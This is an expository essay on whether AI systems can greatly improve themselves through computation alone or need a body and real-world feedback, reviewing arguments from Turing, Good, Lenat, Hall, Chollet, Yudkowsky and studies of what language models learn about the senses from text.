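# Embodiment, real-world feedback and whether intelligence can bootstrap itself

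## What the claim says and where it came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether a machine can become much more intelligent by thinking, simulating and training on its own output, or whether new capability has to come from contact with the world. Chess shows why the first view has defenders. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and played against itself. After four hours of training, it outplayed Stockfish, a champion chess engine. An imaginary task shows why the second view has defenders. Suppose someone asks a data centre full of very capable machines to cure Alzheimer's disease without running an experiment. Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon*, an article on the medical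 promises of AI companies, lists Alzheimer's among the diseases that biologists cannot trace to a single molecule. Biologists also lack equations for the body comparable to those meteorologists have for the atmosphere, and nobody has fully recorded the course of the disease in a living body, so the machines could not simulate it.

The rules of chess determine the result of every possible game, so a computer that has them can produce correct feedback for as long as it runs. Nobody has equivalent rules for the ageing brain, so a computer can't produce feedback about it in the same way. The chess skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

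### Four claims

"Intelligence needs the real world" can mean at least four things. The strongest is the body claim, that a system needs embodiment, meaning a body with sensors and actuators through which it acts on the physical world and senses the results. The AI researcher François Chollet defended a version of it in a 2017 essay. According to the contact claim, a system can do without a body but must receive information from the physical world by some route, and a program that reads the output of a telescope would qualify. The weaker outside-signal claim requires only that something other than the system give it feedback on its performance, and a purely formal procedure for checking proofs would be enough. According to the speed claim, the weakest, computation alone might in principle take a system very far, but progress will be fast only with real-world data.

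The body, contact and outside-signal claims are about necessity, so one clear counterexample would refute any of them. The speed claim is a matter of degree, so it requires estimates of how much data is needed, how long each experiment takes and how much a cleverer experimenter could save. Anyone who makes the contact claim also has to decide whether indirect contact counts, such as when a model has read a century of reports on other people's laboratory work.

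People often take an argument for one of these claims as support for another. SwissCognitive's *For Truly Intelligent AI, We Need to Mimic the Brain's Sensorimotor Principles* (2024) states the body claim in its title. But part of its case, a reply to OpenAI head Sam Altman, is that discovering all of physics would take decades or centuries of building experiments, some of them in space. That argument supports the contact and speed claims but not the body claim, because a program with no body could read the results of an experiment in orbit as well as a robot could.

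The slide happens on the other side too. In a forum exchange titled *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, one participant proposed that a superintelligent machine could gather the missing medical data itself by trying drugs on living cancer tissue or on zebrafish bred to develop cancer within two to four weeks. The other participant called this wildly speculative. But the proposal already assumes the contact claim, since the machine runs experiments. The remaining dispute is about how quickly and easily it could run them.

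### How models learn, and from what

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. The model predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the word or fragment that actually followed more probable. People wrote most of the text, so the training signal comes from outside the model.

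In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded actions more likely. AlphaZero's reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a test suite for software or the rules of a game. It can also come from real-world feedback, a signal about success or failure from physical events, people or markets. Developers also train models on self-generated data, meaning examples that the model or an earlier version of it has produced.

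Suppose a model writes a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem and then trains on the ten best. If a proof checker picks the ten, the loop is open, because a signal enters from outside the model. If the model picks them by its own scoring, the loop is closed, because every signal comes from the model. In these terms, the outside-signal claim is that closed loops cannot raise capability very far.

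The research literature uses the term more broadly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process in which a model enhances its own capabilities without continuous human supervision, and it explicitly allows outside components such as verifiers or teacher models. Its examples include models that select useful pages from the web, models that learn by running code or acting in simulators, and models that write all their own training data. The paper calls the whole cycle "closed-loop", meaning that it runs automatically. A model that a headline calls self-improving may therefore have had an outside signal, and usually it did.

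Recursive self-improvement is more ambitious than training on one's own output. The system improves its learning procedure, its code or the design of its successor, so that each generation is better at making the next. Some researchers expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability.

### Turing's child machine and Good's explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years, and wanted a faster method. Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it fairly easy to program. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again.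 Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

Turing considered the body claim and was not worried that the machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. He argued that the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller's case is weaker evidence than he thought, since she had touch, hands and a body that moved through the world. Turing still required two-way communication with a teacher, which is a form of the outside-signal claim.

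Turing also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number given. In modern terms, each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a text that takes 5,000 such answers to identify requires at least 5,000 rewards or punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Turing concluded that a learning machine also needs a richer channel, such as instructions in a language.

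Turing also argued for the other side. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. This is false, so a machine that only works out consequences can arrive at something new to it and surprising to its maker. Turing compared the most favourable case to an atomic pile above a critical size. A neutron entering a smaller pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but above the critical size the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are subcritical, producing less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few build a whole theory from one. He left open whether a machine could be supercritical. He was also unsure whether to begin with chess or by giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy, and advised trying both.

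Fifteen years later the statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which would lead "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the central passage. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. His argument has no step in which anyone builds the new design and tests whether it works. The omission matters little if that step is quick or the machine can predict its outcome, but if it takes a factory and two years of trials, the explosion proceeds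 at the pace of the trials.

### Why AM and Eurisko ran out of steam

By the time *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviewed the subject, the opposite view had supporters, who called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was half a century of programs that learned for a while and then stalled. They most often cited AM and Eurisko, both by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall found this ironic, because these two programs had come closest to the kind of learning that everyone wanted.

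AM, which appeared in 1976, explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb for forming new concepts and judging which were interesting. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs the steps behind its discoveries. AM began with a definition of equal lists and loosened it to cover lists of the same size. One of its heuristics then turned every list into a string of identical tokens, and Lenat, on seeing these, named them "Numbers". AM went on to define addition and multiplication. It found that some factorisations consist of just two factors, and it arrived at the primes by collecting the numbers that factor in this way. When it restricted addition to primes, it found that the sums covered the even numbers, and it proposed Goldbach's conjecture.

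Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, traced both AM's early success and the later halt in its progress to the programming language Lisp. AM invented concepts by making small changes to Lisp code, and because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, the changed code often expressed a sensible new mathematical idea. But each new field that AM opened up needed new heuristics, which AM could not find. When Lenat applied the same small changes to heuristics written in Lisp, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

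For Eurisko, Lenat designed a language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, so that a small change usually produced a meaningful variant. The program worked in eight fields, including naval fleet design, and in 1981 it won a tournament of the war game Traveller, with some help from Lenat, according to the journalist George Johnson. Lenat also stored Eurisko's control procedure where the program could rewrite it, which made this an early attempt at literal recursive self-improvement. Every such rewrite produced bugs, which Lenat attributed to the program's poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

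Haase found a more general condition, which is that a program has to build on its own inventions to keep finding new concepts. If it can only combine the concepts it started with, the number of new definitions grows as a polynomial in the number of those concepts, and the program soon exhausts them. When it builds on its inventions, the space of possible concepts grows exponentially with each round. AM's number-making heuristic did not meet this condition. It recognised only a small, fixed set of ways to group lists, the tokens it produced had no structure that it could work on again, and AM used it exactly once.

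Both explanations concern how a program represents and searches ideas. AM worked in pure mathematics, which needs no laboratory, so its failure is poor evidence for the body claim or the contact claim. The failure is somewhat more relevant to the outside-signal claim. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) describes how AM's own heuristics graded its discoveries for usefulness and interest, which comes close to a closed loop. However, neither Lenat nor Haase blamed the stall on the lack of an outside judge.

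### Hall on unbounded self-improvement

Hall asked whether there is some level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and called that level "universality". Universality is different from speed, since a machine that thinks a thousand times faster may still reach the same limit. It is also different from the ability to build an equal, since people might one day create a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine could improve without limit.

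Hall found three arguments against universality. The first was that every known animal has a limit to what it can learn. No chimpanzee will build an artificial chimpanzee, however long it works, and humans learn fast in childhood and then level off. The second was that AI programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their makers had fixed in advance, while general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. The third was about inductive bias, the built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern that every learner needs in order to generalise. A bias strong enough to make learning usefully fast also makes it narrow, so any practical learner must be limited.

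Hall's case in favour was longer. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations, and so no prospect of a theorem that learning must stop at some fixed level. (The string comes from outside the learner, so the result concerns how much a system can learn from data and leaves open whether it could learn without data.) Living cells copy themselves although no factory does, so a feat can be possible even when every engineered system fails at it. Evolution faced the same problem as AM and, on the same reasoning, should have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not. Human beings have almost the same genes as chimpanzees but vastly different achievements, which suggested to Hall that our ancestors crossed a threshold. Hall gave some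 weight even to the common feeling that one could learn anything with enough time, while noting that people would hardly notice the ideas they cannot have.

The argument from AI's track record has held up worst. Hall expected that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that language models already resolve complex engineering tasks, and infer that models can take over much of their own development. Eurisko failed because of its poor grasp of programming, which is less of an obstacle now.

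Hall was most persuaded by the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists have slow memories, fixed habits of thought and short lives, but the community outlives them, replaces its basic assumptions from time to time and has no visible upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community does, so universality requires nothing beyond the human level. This also answers the argument from inductive bias, because although one mind may be stuck with the wrong bias, a community can try many until it finds one that "matches the structure of some part of reality". Hall did not expect a sudden takeoff, since on this account a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists must exist first.

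The scientific community in Hall's example does experiments. It uses telescopes, clinics and particle accelerators to check whether a bias fits some part of reality. In evolution, Hall's other example of growth without an evident ceiling, the test is whether actual organisms survive. Both examples are evidence against the bootstrap fallacy as its proponents stated it, because both systems kept improving. But neither improved in a closed loop, so they can't settle whether computation is enough or the contact claim is right. A defender of computation can fairly answer that mathematics is also part of science and runs largely on proof. Hall's own example of an idea far beyond our evolved intuitions was the theory of the universal computer, which no laboratory produced. Hall's analysis doesn't address how much of science's growth depends on measurement and how much on reasoning that a verifier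 could check.

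## The case that intelligence needs a body and an environment

Hall asked how far a program could improve itself, which assumes that intelligence is a property of the program. People who argue that intelligence needs a body and an environment often reject this assumption. They hold that intelligence lies in the interaction between a creature and its surroundings, so a program without a body or surroundings has very little intelligence to improve.

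### Brooks's robots and Harnad's dictionary

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from robots he had built, which had no central model or planner. They consisted of layers, each linking sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Many earlier mobile robots built a model of the room and planned a route through it before moving, but Brooks's robots needed no map because they could sense the room directly. Brooks also argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, and very little time after that to produce language and reasoning. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, interpret him as claiming that intelligence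 requires only perception and action, and that internal models just make it more practical.

The history of computing suggests that moving and sensing are harder than reasoning, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning has to be built on them. Getting computers to play chess and do mathematics was far easier than getting them to grasp an object, a pattern that researchers call Moravec's paradox. And machines became very good at chess before anyone had given them good hands.

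In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, because its symbols mean something to the people who read the output but nothing to the computer. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to sensory input and defining the rest in terms of those. A system that has learned to recognize horses and stripes by sight can attach names to them, and can then learn "zebra" from words alone, as a horse with stripes. The argument supports connecting symbols to the world, but it doesn't show that the system has to control a body to do this. It is also about what symbols mean to a system, not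 how well the system performs, and a chess engine can win whether or not its symbols mean anything to it.

### Chollet's essay and the no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, creator of the deep learning library Keras, used similar ideas to argue against Good's intelligence explosion in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He objected that Good's successors imagine a "brain in jar" whose intelligence can grow without limit whatever its situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for a program that starts such an explosion, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied on his blog, agreeing with parts of the essay but not with the claim in its title that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

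Chollet began by claiming that no intelligence is general. An octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human. To support this, he cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. If every sequence of heads and tails of a given length is equally likely, then exactly half of the sequences that share the same opening flips have heads next, even if those opening flips are a thousand heads in a row. Every prediction rule is therefore right half the time on average, and a rule that does better than that on some sequences does worse on others by the same total amount.

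Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but denied that it describes our world, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will very probably do so again. His example was Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) of being heads, so after four heads and no tails it gives tails one chance in six. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the best possible rule for it always answers 0.73, but Laplace's rule does almost as well within a couple of hundred flips, and it does just as well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would see the pattern in heads, tails, tails repeated over and over, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that Hall relied on, would be more general than a person. None of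 these does much worse than guessing if the coin is fair.

So learners can differ greatly in how many kinds of orderly environment they can handle, and "general" need not mean more than that. The dispute has since resurfaced. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, bases his reply on a distinction between general and universal intelligence. The theorem rules out only universal intelligence, and it has little to do with bodies. The inductive bias that Hall discussed has to suit the learner's surroundings, but it could come from evolution, a programmer or a large amount of text.

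### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use the body or survive more than a few days, because a human brain is hardwired for grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head.

Nobody has tried this, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the answer depends on how those expectations work. The motor cortex, which controls movement, might resemble the rule that always gives 0.73. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails, which also starts at 0.73 but can move towards 0.07 over another thousand flips. He also thought that people at a console would learn to control an octopus-like robot better than the motor cortex could alone, because they would use the rest of their intelligence too. People have driven cars, flown aeroplanes and walked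 on the Moon, although they did not evolve to do any of these things.

The octopus example shows at most that a particular brain suits a particular body, which doesn't imply that a mind needs a body at all. An engineer who had no reason to design a mind that expects to have hands could avoid the problem.

### One part of a larger system

Chollet sees the brain as one component of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture. He later complained on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Keras, Deep Learning, and the Progress of AI*) that people who believe in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a quantity that belongs to one object, like the height of a building. People keep much of their intelligence outside their heads, in notes, books, programs and institutions. Jaegle and a colleague (2022) generalized this, arguing that if intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks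 successfully, it belongs to an agent together with its context, because the agent usually stops performing well when the context changes.

For evidence on culture, the essay cites children who grow up in the wild and can't acquire language when they return, though Chollet admitted that such evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compared their failure to the poor development of the visual cortex in an animal that never sees light. Light and human company were always present in the ancestral environment, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. We therefore can't infer from these cases how much a brain could have stored from the start, let alone how much an engineer could put into a machine.

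He then turned to Go, where human skill depends on centuries of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, surpassed that skill in three days. Civilisation also taught itself, he added, since "we didn't learn from aliens". These examples are a good answer to the claim that a machine must grow up in human culture. They are weaker against the contact claim, because AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of its game and civilisation learned from real-world failures, such as failed harvests and collapsed bridges.

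### The environment as the bottleneck

Chollet's main argument against an intelligence explosion is that improving the brain alone achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself make a factory produce more. He argued that if brains were the limiting factor, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power and would solve problems no one else could solve, but mostly they don't. On the podcast, he said Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not come across a great problem at the right time.

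Barak agreed that intelligence alone rarely gives a person much influence, but he thought a larger, faster simulated population of average humans would speed up science. Yudkowsky objected that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the gap between an ordinary person and John von Neumann shows little about a brain a hundred times larger. The same reasoning applied to the cleverest chimpanzees would lead to the conclusion that no ape could reach the Moon.

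Yudkowsky also estimated the size of the bottleneck. He guessed that if AI researchers ran a thousand times faster inside a virtual world, with computers but without new physics or biology experiments, AI would progress perhaps fifty times faster. That would be an enormous speed-up, but by this estimate waiting for computers would still waste 95% of the extra thinking speed, even though AI experiments are themselves computations. The waste would presumably be larger in medicine, where patients respond at their own pace.

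The essay ends with science, which Chollet considered the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, since better science makes better instruments and these make better science. Yet he thought its progress was roughly linear, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck. On the podcast he cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the importance of past discoveries. The ratings stayed about flat over the past century or so, while spending and the number of scientists grew exponentially. Barak disagreed, arguing that science has been accelerating because physicists use computers and computer engineers use physics, though he offered no measurement. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science has been slow recently, but he blamed human bureaucracy and noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. Flat results from rising effort suggest that discoveries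 are getting harder, but they don't show what would happen if researchers became as easy to copy as software.

Yudkowsky's strongest reply applies to Chollet's whole essay. He agreed that a learner needs some experience to get from broad assumptions to a particular problem. But it does not follow that the learner needs much experience, or that collecting it takes thirty years rather than three days. To show that the learner needs too much experience for an intelligence explosion, Chollet would have needed the kind of estimates that the speed claim requires, and he gave none.

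### What Chollet has said since

Chollet has shifted his emphasis but has not retracted the conclusion. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) formally defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that this definition separates intelligence from skill at a task such as chess, which a developer can inflate with more training data. Experience is essential under this definition, but it need not come through a body.

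In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet still writes that people understand images and language through their experience as embodied agents, which models lack. But he attributes the models' weaknesses mostly to their method, which fits a curve to past data and then freezes it. He proposes a different kind of program as the remedy. According to The Decoder, his laboratory Ndea wants to build a system that improves itself through experience and speeds up science. In the abstract for his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) called for tests of how well systems explore unfamiliar environments.

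Chollet still expects a ceiling on intelligence, but for a new reason. In a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. By Towell's account, Chollet thinks humans are already close to that bound. The limit now depends more on how much any learner can extract from experience and less on the environment. Towell replies with a theorem Chollet used in 2017, which says that no learner is best at everything. Towell argues that humans can therefore be close to the optimum only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. His counterexample is protein folding, in which thousands of parts interact at once, while a person can think about only a handful.

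### Robots as the test of general intelligence

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Cheston Tan and Shantanu Jaiswal (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals or surpasses people across diverse tasks, cannot emerge without embodiment. They accept that machines have matched people at many individual abilities without it.

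One of their reasons is that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A system can't plan a feasible route unless it knows what makes a route feasible, such as the headroom and the load a floor will bear. Another is that language describes the world only partially and from someone's point of view. An explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, for example, ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm. Finally, because no agreed test for AGI exists, they expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has controlled a robot for a long period in live, uncontrolled conditions.

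The route example shows that a planner needs information about buildings, but it could get that information from drawings. The banana example shows that someone must have eaten bananas, which supports the contact claim but leaves open whether the machine has to eat them itself. The robot trial would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced that it does. Tan and Jaiswal also count sensorimotor experience in a virtual environment as embodiment. An agent in a simulated house would therefore qualify, which makes their thesis weaker than the paper's title suggests.

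### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, concluding that AGI is impossible. They argue that an AGI would have to emulate the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. But the brain is a complex system, and so is the world in which an AGI would have to act. They argue that no sample of a complex system's past is adequate for training such a model, because the system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and its averages over time do not reliably predict what it will do.

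Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a practical difficulty and called it an impossibility. They offer no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. They show that existing mathematics cannot fully model a complex system, but to exclude future mathematics they appeal to the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport also denies that a perfect model is necessary, because people are complex systems themselves and get by in a complex world with partial and often mistaken models of it. A self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, which doesn't require the reliability of a mathematical proof. An AGI needs to do what people do, but it doesn't have to copy a brain to do it.

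Later evidence has weakened their example of language. They considered mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and thought nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed the Turing test, where people try to tell a machine from a human in conversation. The test doesn't cover every possible conversation, but the models learned from just the kind of data that was supposed to be inadequate.

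### Ma and Narayanan's grounded agent without a body

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, of the University of Southern California, try to preserve Harnad's case for grounding without requiring a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as the link to things outside the symbols that gives the symbols consistent meanings. They then collect five published definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's from 2019, and extract four properties that together would satisfy all of them.

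- **Motivation.** An agent with a goal must rank some states of the world above others. A model that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so it needs grounding. Some biologists and neuroscientists tie motivation to a living body's effort to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a digital environment could supply another.
- **Prediction.** This needs no grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
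- **Understanding of causes.** An agent learns what causes what by acting and observing the changes. Its environment must follow consistent rules, but these need not be physical.
- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs a way to value states, which again requires grounding, and a way to reach better ones. Programs that learned chess and Go by trial and error managed the second part with no body.

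In their thought experiment, a language model on a server has to earn a certain sum of money in a fixed time. It can read and write files, write its own tools and use the internet. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the average return of each method and put more effort into the best. A cooperative human carries out its instructions, for example by transferring money or getting past a website's check for bots, but contributes no ideas.

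The example is a good argument that an agent can do complex work without a body of its own. The physical world is still involved, because the assistant has a body and the customers decide whether to pay. Their payment is real-world feedback, so the agent would satisfy the contact claim.

Of the two claims in their title, the claim that intelligence does not need a body is easier to establish. It requires only one possible bodiless agent with all four properties, whereas showing that intelligence needs grounding requires excluding every ungrounded route. They note that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, and assume that whatever else is needed must be on their list. They are also unclear about how much grounding demands. In one passage they count chess and Go as suitable environments, which would mean that a formal rule is enough, but elsewhere they require rewards to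 reflect "real-world utility".

Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied form, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They think a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, but that a body might be the only practical way to learn it.

### Body or environment

One way to sort these arguments is to ask what would be lost if a data stream and access to someone else's instruments replaced the body. The loss would be greatest for Brooks, who was interested in creatures that move around and stay alive in a changing world, which requires a body. Tan and Jaiswal's case for robots also still holds, since a machine needs a body to do household work. The octopus example is about bodies too, but only about a mismatch between one brain and one body.

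The other arguments in Chollet's essay require only an environment. Dependence on culture, great problems and slow experiments would limit a program on a server as much as a robot. Jaegle's contexts can consist of language and other agents, and Ma and Narayanan reject outright the claim that intelligence needs a body. Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if sound, would apply to robots as much as to chatbots, so a body would not help. Harnad's argument is the hardest to classify because it requires a connection to the things that words stand for, and whether text written by people with bodies can provide one is partly an empirical matter. Evidence on this question comes from blind people and from models that learned only from text.

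## What text alone teaches about the physical world

One measurable part of this question is how much a learner can find out about physical things from words alone. It can learn something, because people wrote the words after seeing, touching and dropping those things. A model trained on cookery books, accident reports and repair manuals receives second-hand observations. If the model does well, that counts against the body claim but not the contact claim, since somebody had to make the observations.

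### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that text is not enough is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen an island, but it is very good at statistics and can eventually predict how one person will answer the other. It then starts intercepting the messages and poses as one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recounts the argument, the octopus would not understand the instructions, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

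Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. According to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), their proof is convincing under some common definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning is defined as a link between language and something outside it, a system trained only on language can't have it, and no test score could refute that. The catapult story adds the testable prediction that the octopus will give itself away when something new happens.

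What the octopus can learn about the physical world depends on what it has read. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) supposes that it has also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. That traffic would include a lot about coconuts and catapults.

The octopus argument is strongest if symbols can be grounded only through causal or informational links to the world, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out. The main reply, proposed by some philosophers, is that a match in structure can ground them instead. People use words for similar things in similar ways, so a model that predicts text well may come to arrange its internal representations roughly as the things themselves are arranged, with red closer to orange than to green.

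Structure alone leaves some ambiguity. A full list of the distances between towns is enough to draw a map, but the map might be upside down or mirrored and still fit the list. A few fixed points would resolve this ambiguity. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of classroom materials, suggests that the octopus might find such points by noticing that certain words appear when the tide changes, or by looking for constants such as π, which have the same value everywhere. It would also have to prefer simple explanations, because a practically infinite number of theories would fit the messages.

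### Colour and space inside the models

Researchers look for such structure with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a fact about the world, such as a city's latitude, from the numbers inside a model as it processes the city's name. If the formula also works for cities that were not used to fit it, the model's internal state contains the information, though this doesn't show that the model uses it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reviews several such results. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) recovered coordinates in space and time from language models, and Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained only on text reproduced part of the structure of human colour perception.

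Chlapanis and colleagues studied two of Google's Gemma 3 models using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that rose and fell with human ratings of words on dimensions such as taste, touch and emotion. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the researchers held a feature at a high level, the smaller model listed more properties of the matching kind, so the features do affect its output. However, these models also accept images, so the result can't show what text contributes by itself.

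### Asking models and people the same questions

Another method is to give a language model a questionnaire that psychologists have already given to people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The questions covered 18 dimensions. Seven, including how arousing a word is and how easily people can imagine what it stands for, did not refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

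People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues used how much people agree with each other as the benchmark. In the table, a model matches people on a dimension if there was no evidence that it agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor matches (of 7) | Sensory matches (of 6) | Motor matches (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
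| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short on all eleven sensory and motor dimensions. Images seem to explain part of GPT-4's lead. It improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions most closely linked to vision in people's own ratings, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was only 26%. This is not a controlled experiment, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than training on images, and the companies disclosed little about training. But a general improvement in the model would not obviously favour the dimensions linked to vision.

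Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor scores may be especially poor because people seldom write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Only the second explanation would support the claim about embodiment.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, give some reason to doubt it. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate set. The similarity between its overall pattern of sensorimotor ratings and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Another version, trained only on Dutch sensory ratings, also improved on English motor ratings, from 0.105 to 0.345. Neither version gained a body or new sensory input, so much of the information was probably already in the model and the questionnaire had failed to elicit it.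 Still, the ratings came from people with bodies, and part of the gain may come from learning how people use a rating scale. Training on a question-and-answer version of the task helped far less.

The models in the table are now several generations old. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch and self-motion, the best reached a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87 for people. Larger models did better. But when the models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, the best reached only 0.38 against a ceiling of 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. They produced more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. The models could connect a word with experience when asked to, but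 they made different connections from people when the task was open-ended. The choice of words does not explain the difference between the tasks, which remained when the comparison used only the 93 words they shared.

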